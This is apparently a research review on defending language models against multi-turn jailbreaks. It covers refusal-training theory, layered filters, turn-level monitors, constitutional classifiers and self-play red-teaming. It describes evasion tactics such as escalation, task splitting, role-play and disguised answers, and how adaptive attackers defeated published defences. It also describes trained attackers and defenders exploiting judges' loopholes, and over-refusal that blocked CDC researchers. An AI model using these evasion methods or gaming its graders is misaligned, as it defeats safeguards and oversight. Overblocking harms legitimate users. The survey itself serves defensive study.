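To say when training on single requests does help, Li and colleagues look at each point in a reply where the next token could be unsafe. Call everything the model has read and written up to that point the context c, and let Q(c) be the probability that the next token is unsafe. A context in a conversation counts as covered if it has a counterpart c̄ in the training data, with the same harmful aim, where training has worked. The bound uses five quantities:

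- Δ measures suppression in training. At the counterpart, the unsafe probability has fallen at least by a factor of e^Δ.
- ε is the transfer slack. It limits how much worse the unsafe probability can be in the conversation than at the counterpart for the new model, and how much lower for the old model, to a factor of e^ε each.
- B is the risk budget, the sum of the old model's unsafe probabilities over all risky contexts that are expected to come up.
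- ρ is the share of B that belongs to covered contexts.
- L is the leakage, the total increase in unsafe probability at contexts without cover.

For a covered context, the definitions give

Q_new(c) ≤ e^ε · Q_new(c̄) ≤ e^(ε−Δ) · Q_old(c̄) ≤ e^(2ε−Δ) · Q_old(c)

The slack enters twice because the argument goes from the conversation to the training data and back. Contexts without cover keep their old risk, plus any leakage. If every unsafe reply contains at least one unsafe token at a risky context, adding everything up gives

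R(T) ≤ ρ · e^(2ε−Δ) · B + (1 − ρ) · B + L

The covered part shrinks only if suppression (Δ) is more than twice the transfer slack (ε). Leakage must also be smaller than the reduction it offsets.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let B be 0.8 and let training make unsafe tokens 20 times less likely, so that Δ is about 3. Let ε be 0.5, ρ 0.7 and L 0.02. The factor e^(2ε−Δ) is then about 0.14, and

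R(T) ≤ 0.7 · 0.14 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.02 ≈ 0.34

The any-turn ASR can't exceed R(T), so it is at most 34%. Perfect suppression would lower the bound only to 26%, because the uncovered 30% of the budget would remain. If ε were 1.6, the two transfers would lose a factor of about 25, more than the factor of 20 gained in training, and the bound would be worse than the original budget. Earlier turns affect a model's representations, which is a reason to expect considerable slack.

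Because TRACE-Erasure acts on a limited list of tokens, Li and colleagues add the condition that the list must include most of the unsafe options. If it captured only 60% of the old unsafe probability at some position, removing those tokens completely would still leave 40%. With ε at 0.5, the transfer could multiply this by e, to about 109% of the old value. Training must also make every unsafe token on the list less likely, which the loss does not ensure.

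#### What the bound leaves open

The budget B applies the old model's probabilities to the conversations that the attacker has with the new model, so it is not the old model's actual risk. An attacker who meets more resistance may try harder and reach contexts where the old model would have been especially likely to fail. These contexts count towards B even if the old model never reached them in its own conversations. In the example above, the old model's R(T) could have been 0.3. A guarantee of 0.34 for the new model would then not prove that the new model is safer, even though 0.34 is less than half the budget.

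B can also be too large to be useful, because it adds up probabilities over tokens. A reply with 300 risky positions and a 1% chance of an unsafe token at each adds 3 to B, although one reply can add at most 1 to the number of unsafe replies. If every reply were like this, halving B would still allow 1.5 unsafe replies per reply, a limit that no model can exceed.

Li and colleagues do not estimate the coverage, slack or leakage of any real model, so they cannot yet use the theory to certify any of the models they trained. Their case for TRACE-Erasure rests on tests against seven multi-turn attacks. It had the lowest ASR of the methods they compared on every attack, but it also refused more harmless prompts.

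## The case for not relying on trained refusals alone

All the methods so far try to make the model itself refuse more reliably. Some researchers doubt this can ever be enough. A developer has to choose a defence before releasing it, and attackers can then study how it responds and keep trying until something works. Self-play such as GPT-Red's lets a defender adapt during training, but the model stops learning once it is released. These researchers would combine the model's refusals with filters that check conversations from outside the model and rules for suspending abusive accounts.

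Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The 12 included both circuit breaking, which trains the model, and defences that only add instructions to the prompt. The result is therefore a reason to distrust weakly tested defences of any kind, including new layers of defence added to trained refusals.

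How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. For a single attempt,

Pr(harmful help gets through) = Pr(model gives it) · Pr(filter misses it, given that the model gave it)

Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10% of attempts and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two failures are unrelated, only 1% of attempts succeed. But if the disguises that get past the model also get past the filter, the filter could miss nearly all the harmful answers and add almost no protection. False alarms roughly add up, so if the model refuses 3% of harmless requests and the filter blocks another 2%, the combined system turns away about 5%.

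### Tests of models in public use

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has measured what the model layer does without much help. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks, spread over 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a role, split up the task or escalate gradually. Some of the results, rounded:

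| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. A single setting, Grok's reasoning mode, changed the multi-turn attack success rate by 45 percentage points. Newer models were not always safer, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn attack success rate of 16.2%.

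All three Amazon models did better in conversation than on single prompts, which is hard to explain if extra turns only help the attacker. This may be partly because the two halves of the test don't seem to use the same tasks. Failures on single prompts were most common for hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, whereas the multi-turn goals included murder and extracting a model's hidden instructions. Comparing models within one half is therefore safer than comparing the two halves. The multi-turn figures are also calculated per attack, not per conversation. An average conversation contained 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

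Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products. This is a suitable way to test how well refusals hold by themselves, but it gives little evidence of what a user of the product could obtain. The leading models have also changed since May, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest some improvement.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four finished products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Investigators asked two platforms for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards reacted on all four, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around them with common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12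 hours. After research, surveillance and interviews with experts, GAO judged the information feasible. None of it was new, but the platforms put it together in hours instead of weeks or months.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published research, which failed on every platform. The investigators succeeded only when they improvised follow-ups based on the replies. One company suspended the covert account, but only after the test was over. OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. A test that grades each reply separately would give ChatGPT a pass rate above 99%, but when GAO looked at what the investigators had at the end, it found a usable plan.

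Four tests, one per platform, can't show how often such attempts succeed. They also pose a problem for the layered view, because these products already had more than one layer. Anthropic told GAO that it designs safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". Brinsa objects that layers help only if they check different things. If each one infers the user's purpose from what the user says, the same lie can defeat them all. In the formula above, the filter's chance of missing the harm would then be high in the cases where the model had already failed.

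Neither Cisco's test nor GAO's separates the effect of the model from that of the filters around it. The Safety Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, partly does. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations, one of which applies common adversarial techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

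The firm tested closed models through the developers' own services, which can apply filters, and ran open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) itself without safety classifiers. A closed model may therefore score higher than an open one because of better training, the service's filters or both. The launch article distinguishes refusals by the service from refusals by the model. More sophisticated attacks are left for later versions of the index, so a high score is limited evidence of how well a model would resist a patient attacker.

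### Deciding when a conversation has become dangerous

A monitor that reads messages one at a time may find nothing to flag in a multi-turn attack, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes. A safeguard therefore has to follow the whole conversation and act before the attacker has the answer, but not so early that it cuts off people who are only curious.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built TurnGate, a monitor that checks each answer before the user sees it. TurnGate receives the main model's draft together with the conversation so far, and either passes the draft on or replaces it with a refusal. In their study, a refusal also ends the conversation.

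The right moment to block is the turn at which the next answer would complete the harmful goal. For a goal g, a history hₜ and a draft answer aₜ, let Suff(hₜ, aₜ, g) be 1 if all this information together would let a capable person carry out g, and 0 otherwise. The critical turn is

t\* = the smallest t with Suff(hₜ, aₜ, g) = 1

In a harmless conversation, no turn is critical, so t\* is infinite. Because the definition includes the draft answer, two conversations with identical questions can have different critical turns. For example, a general answer to a question about purifying a chemical may be safe, while an answer that supplies the missing detail may be dangerous.

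To get training data, Shen and colleagues ran an attack program that tries different questions, goes back when one fails, and stops once a judge decides that it has enough information. They started it from 400 harmful requests in chemistry and cybersecurity, and they also generated conversations from 400 harmless requests with similar technical vocabulary. With 20 conversations per request, this made 16,000. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the correct decision at each turn and then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

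| Situation | TurnGate passes the answer | TurnGate blocks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversation | Small reward | Penalty for a false alarm |
| Attack, before turn t\* | Small reward | Penalty for blocking early, times (1 − φ) |
| Attack, at turn t\* | Penalty for a miss | Reward for a timely block |

The factor φ grows towards 1 as the block gets closer to the critical turn. In one version it is t/t\*, so blocking an attack on turn 4 that would have succeeded on turn 5 incurs only a fifth of the full penalty.

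On conversations from requests outside its training set, TurnGate blocked 41.4% of attacks at the right turn and 40.9% too early, and missed 17.7%. Before reinforcement learning, it missed 37.9%. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, let through 99.8% of the harmless conversations but also 99.8% of the attacks.

Shen and colleagues credit part of the gain to reading the draft answers, but their own comparison supports this only weakly. GPT-5.2, instructed to act as a monitor but not trained for the task, missed 78.7% of attacks when it saw the answers. With different instructions and only the user's messages, it missed 41.2%, though it also blocked many more harmless conversations. The labels for each turn probably matter more. A version of the small model trained only on labels for whole conversations missed few attacks, but it blocked most of them too early and also blocked 39% of the harmless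 conversations.

TurnGate blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues chose these to resemble attacks, so the rate for ordinary users should be much lower. But among people who do ask such technical questions, TurnGate could block far more harmless conversations than attacks. If one in every 1,000 of these conversations were an attack, it would block about 200 harmless ones for each attack it stopped.

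The filter is also vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. Shen and colleagues let the attack program run against the live system and adjust after each block. The attack success rate was 26% after one round of five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds. Other filters did worse, but an attacker with time to keep trying would still usually get past this one.

Ma and colleagues' THRD needs no training. It keeps a running estimate of risk, based on instructions to a language model. At each turn the model rates the latest message from 1 to 5, and the score is

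F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √( α·H² + β·A² )

where R is the rating. H is a constant γ if a check of the earlier conversation found signs of an attack and 0 if it didn't. A is also γ or 0, depending on whether the previous answer could have helped an attacker. The constants α and β set the weight of the two checks. The factor in front of the root is 1 when R is 1 and 0 when R is 5, so the past counts most when the new message looks innocent. With invented values of 2 for γ and 0.5 for both α and β, a message rated 2 scores 2 + 0.75 · 2 = 3.5 if both checks raised an alarm.

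THRD adds a further penalty when the score has not fallen over three turns in a row. A low score leads to a normal answer, a medium one to an answer under safety instructions, and a high one to a refusal. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message in the conversation. Ma and colleagues argue that these messages are probably part of the same attack, and that checking them would only give the attacker more chances.

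The success rate of two strong multi-turn attacks on two small open models fell from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. Qwen2.5-7B refused 12.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 9.6%, and Llama-3-8B refused 18.8%, up from 16.0%. Ma and colleagues trace most mistaken refusals to single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

XSTest consists of separate prompts, so these figures don't show how much harm it does to refuse the rest of a conversation. False alarms add up over turns, just as harmful replies do. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, a person who sent 20 of them would have an 18% chance of having the rest of the conversation refused. THRD also times its refusals less exactly than TurnGate, because it checks an answer only after the user has received it, which is too late if that answer completes the harmful goal.

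*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises both systems for reducing a conversation to a single judgement. It uses separate gates to check intent, the context the user claims, consistency and the finished answer, and any one of them can block the reply. Separate gates may catch an attack that looks mild on average but strange in one respect, though they also create four points at which a harmless request can be blocked by mistake.

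A monitor can send the model advice instead of blocking. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), the monitor can advise the model, before it answers, to add a caution, ask about the user's purpose, leave something out or steer towards another goal, with refusal as the last option. A false alarm may then mean only one extra question for an innocent user. A dishonest user can lie in reply, as GAO's investigators did about their purpose.

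### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The monitors above were research projects with small models. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters for a commercial service with far more traffic, so their false alarm rate must be much lower. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written set of rules about which content to allow. The rules in these studies concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't extend to phishing or most of the other harms in multi-turn tests.

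*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Attackers later found ways past it because neither classifier compared the answer with the prompt that led to it. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless material or have the model disguise its answer.

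In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the preceding conversation. Paid testers tried to find a method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer roughly one time in five.

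The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues saved most of this by checking in two stages. The final system begins with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the main model's own internal activations. At each token t it estimates the probability of harm as

pₜ = σ( w · ψₜ + b )

where ψₜ stands for the activations at that token, σ is the logistic function, and training sets w and b. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. During training, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over a window of neighbouring tokens. Otherwise a single odd token could make a whole harmless answer look dangerous.

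The probe doesn't refuse suspicious exchanges but sends them to a larger classifier, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. According to *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, an explanation from the United Nations University, the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the larger classifier. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, notes that Google DeepMind published a similar combination in the same month.

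Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation. The system flagged 0.05% of real exchanges in a trial where it ran in the background without blocking anything. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

That last result depends on who was trying. Paid testers had also failed to find such a method against an intermediate version with two stages but no probe. Experts outside the programme then found several, with considerable effort and automated tools. Even so, attackers who evade a filter may have to make the model write in a distorted way, which can make its answers worse. Trained refusals alone don't force them to do this. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from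 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

Because most users never ask about pathogens, an average over all traffic can also hide a heavy burden on the few who do. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak (Constantin, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, 2026). In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but virology and toxicology remained off limits (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

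### The reply from those who train refusals

Supporters of better refusal training can answer that filters have the same weakness as the models they protect, because most filters also learn from known attacks. TurnGate missed 21% of cybersecurity attacks when it had trained on that subject, but 50% when it had trained only on chemistry. Its miss rate on chemistry attacks likewise rose from 12% to 41% when it had trained only on cybersecurity. It also gave less protection against a different attack program than against the one that had produced its training data.

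*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) trained three guard models on 779 conversations, about half of them from existing collections of attacks. Kim gave the guards either the full conversation or a compressed list of the user's messages. The guards detected between 17% and 99% of a separate set of multi-turn attacks, depending on the guard and the format. One compressed format raised one guard's detection rate from 55% to 94% and lowered another's from 75% to 24%. A developer therefore can't assume that a guard model will recognize attacks just because it was trained on many.

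A developer can retrain and replace a filter without changing the main model, so they can respond faster to a new attack. Attackers can still adapt to each new filter, but they have less time before the developer replaces it.

The layered view fits open-weight models less well, because anyone who downloads one can run it without filters, and nobody can suspend their account. In an earlier Cisco test of such models, reported in Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, multi-turn attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, two to ten times as often as single prompts. Better refusal training would help against users who run the model unmodified, but it would help less against people who modify the weights, since they can remove much of the model's ability to refuse, as the makers of the altered copy used in TRACE-Erasure did.

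Even a company that controls its models doesn't always have its filters running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The model's trained refusals remained in place during that time, but they may not have stopped a persistent attacker.

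## Does the training attacker keep finding new attacks?

A defender trained alongside an attacker learns only from the attacks that attacker produces, so the case for self-play depends on the attacker continuing to change its methods. If it repeats a few methods, self-play is just a compute-intensive way to produce another limited collection of attacks. This question matters less for methods that suppress harmful answers, because they depend less on how an attack is worded.

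### Why attackers collapse

Attacker collapse means that a trained attacker, whatever its task, has narrowed to a few strategies. A collapsed attacker may still win most of its games, so a high reward doesn't rule out collapse.

Reinforcement learning encourages collapse because the attacker usually earns as much for a success with an old method as for one with a new method. Suppose an attacker can choose among several tactics for the same task, and tactic k earns an average reward rₖ. If training penalises distance from the original model with weight β, as Self-RedTeam does, the attacker with the best total score uses tactic k with a probability π(k) proportional to

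π₀(k) · e^(rₖ/β)

where π₀(k) is the probability before training. Let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0, and let two tactics start out equally likely but succeed 60% and 50% of the time. With β at 0.01, the value in Self-RedTeam, the best attacker would use the slightly better tactic e^10 times as often as the other, or about 22,000 times. Real training stops long before that point, but it moves the attacker in that direction.

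A fixed defender makes this worse because the best tactic never stops working, as it eventually can against a defender that learns.

Sharing weights causes a different problem, because the attacker can pick up the defender's tendency to refuse. This happened with Llama in Self-RedTeam, where the attacker refused about a quarter of the requests to rewrite a seed. When Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama with its refusals removed, the attacker refused only 7%.

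### How to measure variety

Self-BLEU measures how many of each attack's short word sequences also occur in the other attacks, so a high score means repetitive wording. An attacker can lower its score just by paraphrasing.

Embedding similarity is less sensitive to paraphrase. A separate model turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and researchers average the cosine similarity over all pairs. But the result depends heavily on the subject, so a request about fraud and one about weapons will look different even if both use the same role-play.

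The effective number of strategies comes closer to what matters. A judge assigns each attack to a category, and if pₖ is the share of attacks in category k, then

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ and N = 2^H

H is the entropy and N is the effective number of strategies. An attacker that uses four strategies equally often has an N of 4. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, N is only about 1.2. The measure is limited by its list of categories, because an attack that fits none of them can't count as a new strategy.

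### What a learning opponent changed in Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues compared their self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. They took about 250 attacks from each near the end of training, using the same seeds, and had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics.

| | Attacker trained alone | Self-play attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
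| Entropy H | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of strategies N | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker that trained alone nearly always wrapped the request in a detailed context. The self-play attacker did this about as often as it softened the wording or only implied the harm. The gap was smaller when only harmless seeds were counted, with effective numbers of about 3.3 for the attacker that trained alone and 4.9 for the self-play attacker. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by embedding similarity. The attacker that trained alone kept returning to subjects such as disinformation campaigns, even when its seeds were about something else.

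These results are good evidence that a learning opponent helps prevent collapse, but weaker evidence that the attacker discovers new attacks. Self-play raised embedding diversity only about 4% above that of the untrained model's attacks, so it mostly preserved variety that the model already had. The tactics in the table also came from an existing list.

To show that the attacks were new, Liu and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The self-play attacks had a perplexity of 24.7 under the untrained model, compared with 8.6 for the baseline attacks. The paper is inconsistent about whether the baseline attacks came from the untrained model or from the attacker trained alone. Text with high perplexity also isn't necessarily a good attack, since gibberish would score highly too.

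More varied attacks didn't always produce a stronger defender. In the diversity tests, self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks. Yet Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 31.6% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak when trained this way, compared with 51.0% when trained with hidden reasoning (neither version included SFT). The version trained without reasoning also refused somewhat more harmless requests.

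### GPT-Red and its many defenders

A defender that learns isn't always enough to keep the attacker finding new attacks, as OpenAI's early runs with a single defender showed. Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker produced more varied attacks against several defenders with different strengths, because it had to look for each one's weaknesses. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one of them on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its opponents. A varied set of opponents can therefore partly make up for opponents that don't learn.

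In self-play, the attacker might also drop a method when the defender learns to resist it, then return to it once the defender no longer resists it. To test for this cycle, Wallace and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of one training run. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, early and late, while early attackers did poorly. Attackers that trained alone did well mainly against their own opponent and were more likely to collapse.

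This is the best evidence so far that an attacker can keep improving, but it comes only from tasks in which a user tries to override a developer's instructions. Success against more defenders also doesn't by itself show a wider range of strategies. Wallace and colleagues judged the final GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse by reading them, and they don't report an effective number of strategies. Some of their tests of GPT-5.6 use attacks from earlier training runs that had each specialized in one type of attack, so some of the variety in OpenAI's attacks may come from combining attackers.

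### MAGIC: separate models for attack and defence

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue that the roles need separate models. Training one model to attack better and refuse better pushes the same weights in opposing directions, so the two gradients conflict. Paulus and colleagues had already separated the players in AdvGame. MAGIC, which appeared in February 2026, also gives its attacker a head start and trains the models in turn:

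1. The attacker goes through SFT on disguised requests with written-out reasoning. The harmful ones cover 20 ways of rewriting a request, such as role-play, persuasion and translation.
2. With the attacker frozen, the defender writes four answers to each attack and learns from their rewards through GRPO.
3. With the defender frozen, the attacker rewrites each seed in four ways and learns from the defender's reactions.
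4. The two models keep taking turns, with a switch every 15 steps.

Wen and colleagues also strengthen the safety theorem behind Self-RedTeam, which allowed a defender at equilibrium to give an unsafe answer some of the time. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, even one the attacker never sends. A defender that meets this condition gives only answers with the highest available reward. Refusal earns at least 0 and unsafe answers earn less, so the defender never gives an unsafe answer. But this condition is hard to meet in training, because in practice the defender learns only from the prompts its attacker writes.

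On disguised WildJailbreak requests, the attack success rate was 44.2% for Qwen2.5-7B trained with Self-RedTeam and 19.8% for the same model trained with MAGIC. Both versions were much more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming, with up to three turns and ten plans for each goal, succeeded on 94.9% of goals against the original model, 89.9% against the Self-RedTeam version and 85.4% against the MAGIC version.

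These comparisons can't isolate the effect of separate weights, because MAGIC also differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge, its training algorithm and the attacker's head start. The learning attacker also didn't produce the lowest ASR. The defender's ASR on WildJailbreak was 12.7% when Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after SFT, and 8.0% when the attacker skipped SFT. The full method answered more harmless requests than either version, so the learning attacker seems to have improved the balance between safety and helpfulness rather than safety alone.

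#### Where MAGIC's attacker ran out of ideas

Wen and colleagues tested how well the attacker's skill transfers by having it rewrite 600 harmful requests once each. It succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. It also did better than the untrained attacker against three other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker.

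The attacker improved early in training but later had increasing trouble finding better attacks. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the game settling into an equilibrium. X-Teaming's success rate suggests instead that the defender still had many weaknesses, but that an attacker that rewrites single messages couldn't find the ones that appear in multi-turn conversations.

With the head start, reinforcement learning produced a broader mix of attacks, including some types that were rare or absent in the SFT data, whereas an attacker trained without it increasingly relied on a few types. Some of the attacks that Wen and colleagues call novel combine known methods, such as role-play and translation, which were both in the SFT data. Such combinations can still be useful for training, since 20 methods make 190 possible pairs, but an attacker that only recombines methods still depends on the ones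 its developers gave it.

### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play: two adapters on a frozen model

In May 2026, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, made a related argument against shared weights. A model that attacks itself has the same blind spots in both roles, they argue, so it puts too little pressure on its own defence. If r is the defender's reward, one update of a shared model follows the average of

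r · [ ∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack) ]

When the defender resists the attack, r is positive, and the update makes the defender's answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, r is negative and both effects reverse. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid attacks it can already resist, without finding fundamentally stronger ones.

This doesn't quite follow, because a separate attacker would also abandon attacks that fail. The model also gets different instructions for each role, so it can learn to behave differently in each. The better argument is that an update meant for one role can affect the other, as it did when Llama's attacker refused to attack.

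La Malfa and colleagues also show that self-play has an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything. If the attacker narrows to prompts for which no answer scores better than a refusal, the defender gains nothing by answering and can end up refusing harmless requests too. This can happen even if the attacker never gets harmful help.

Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, for each role. For a weight matrix W of the original model, the two players use

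W_attack = W + P₁Q₁ and W_defend = W + P₂Q₂

where the P and Q matrices are so thin that they contain few numbers. Training changes only these matrices, so an update to one player leaves the other's weights alone. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest adapters added about 2% to the number of parameters.

La Malfa and colleagues gave the attackers 100 harmful requests to disguise and had GPT-5.4 judge the results. They tested each attacker against the original Qwen2.5 model and against the other method's defender.

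| Attacker | Original 3B model | Original 7B model | Other method's 3B defender | Other method's 7B defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 18% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | 35% | 24% | 17% | 18% |

The results against the original models are the clearer comparison, because the other columns combine one method's attack with the other's defence. Even there, separate weights may not explain all of ABS's advantage. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the results, which the paper reprints, Self-RedTeam's 3B attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack. Some of ABS's advantage at that size may therefore come from producing an attack more often.

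Better attackers didn't consistently produce better defenders. The 3B ABS defender clearly improved on Self-RedTeam's, but attacks succeeded more often against the 14B ABS defender than against Self-RedTeam's on four of five tests. Some training runs also broke down and produced nonsense. Because the ABS attacker and defender share a frozen model, giving them separate adapters may not remove blind spots that come from that model.

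### Winning by exploiting the judge or the rules

The attacker is rewarded whenever the judge records a success, even if the defender did nothing dangerous, so one easy way to win is to change the task. In Self-RedTeam's comparison, when the attacker trained alone, only about 60% of its rewrites kept their seed's label of harmful or harmless. The full method discourages this by rewarding rewrites that stay faithful to the seed.

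MAGIC has no such reward, and its refusal reward depends on the seed's label instead of the rewritten prompt's. This leaves a loophole. The defender gains 1 point for a harmless answer and 0.5 for refusing when the seed was harmful, and loses the same amounts otherwise. Apart from a small reward for format, the attacker gets the opposite:

| Attack from a harmful seed | Defender's answer | Attacker's reward |
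|---|---|---|
| Still harmful | Refusal | −1.5 |
| Now harmless | Harmless help | −0.5 |
| Still harmful | Harmful help | 1.5 |

A real success still earns the attacker the highest reward. But if the defender refuses three of the four rewrites in a GRPO group and the fourth has become a harmless question, training reinforces the fourth. Training also penalises the defender for answering that question properly. The attacker's instructions include keeping the seed's intent, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

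Even a judge that follows exact rules can have loopholes. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguity as a common trick, and one of their attackers specialized in it. The researchers back up GPT-Red's automatic validity checks by inspecting samples themselves. The automatic checks catch an attacker that breaks the rules more easily than they catch one that exploits a badly written rule.

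A defender can also learn to satisfy the judge instead of becoming safer. The results of Wen and colleagues on the plain harmful requests in HarmBench show how much the choice of judge can matter:

| Qwen2.5-7B | ASR according to Qwen3Guard | ASR according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges agree on the original model but not on the trained ones. Qwen3Guard supplied MAGIC's training rewards, so MAGIC's defender may have learnt to exploit Qwen3Guard's errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam's defender was trained with WildGuard and shows a gap about as large. Wen and colleagues think GPT-4o's finer scale makes it a stricter judge of well-trained defenders. Whatever the reason, the improvement looks much smaller with a judge that wasn't used in training.

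Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam using GPT-4o to judge X-Teaming and a separate classifier to judge two other attack programs, and the ASR fell in every test. This makes it unlikely that the defenders learnt only to give responses that WildGuard rates as safe. It doesn't show how many of the attacks counted as successful in training really succeeded.

### Different words, same strategy

The attacks from ABS show why text overlap is a poor measure of strategy. Their wording was more varied than that of Self-RedTeam's attacks at all three model sizes. At 7B, Self-BLEU, which measures text overlap, was 0.646 for ABS and 0.670 for Self-RedTeam. But embedding similarity was higher for ABS at 3B, lower at 7B and almost the same at 14B.

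La Malfa and colleagues credit the attackers' success to more varied wording and greater length. The lengths differed much more than the wording did. The 7B attacker wrote about 251 tokens per attack, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam. Longer versions of the same few strategies could explain the results just as well.

None of these measures is designed for conversations. Suppose an attacker always uses the same four tactics in the same order, one per message. Researchers counting by message would record four strategies, but every conversation follows the same escalation strategy, which a defender could learn to recognize. Researchers would have to classify whole conversations by how they move towards the goal, including what the attacker does after a refusal.

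Variety in single-message attacks also seems to help little in conversation. In the X-Teaming test by Wen and colleagues, 50.7% of individual attack plans worked against the original Qwen2.5-7B, and 50.4% worked after Self-RedTeam training.

### A test that could settle the question

A fair test would give several attackers the same amount of compute and count how many new multi-turn strategies each one finds. A strategy would count as new only if it appeared in neither the attacker's starting data nor earlier attacks. The defenders should be models the attacker hasn't trained with. Judges that took no part in training should confirm each success, and people should check a sample. The test would also need an untrained attacker with the same tools for comparison, because search alone can find many attacks.

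OpenAI has run part of such a test. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks and measured how many each solved as it used more tokens. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones. The test covered prompt injection, counted solved tasks instead of strategies, and left out the computation needed to train GPT-Red.

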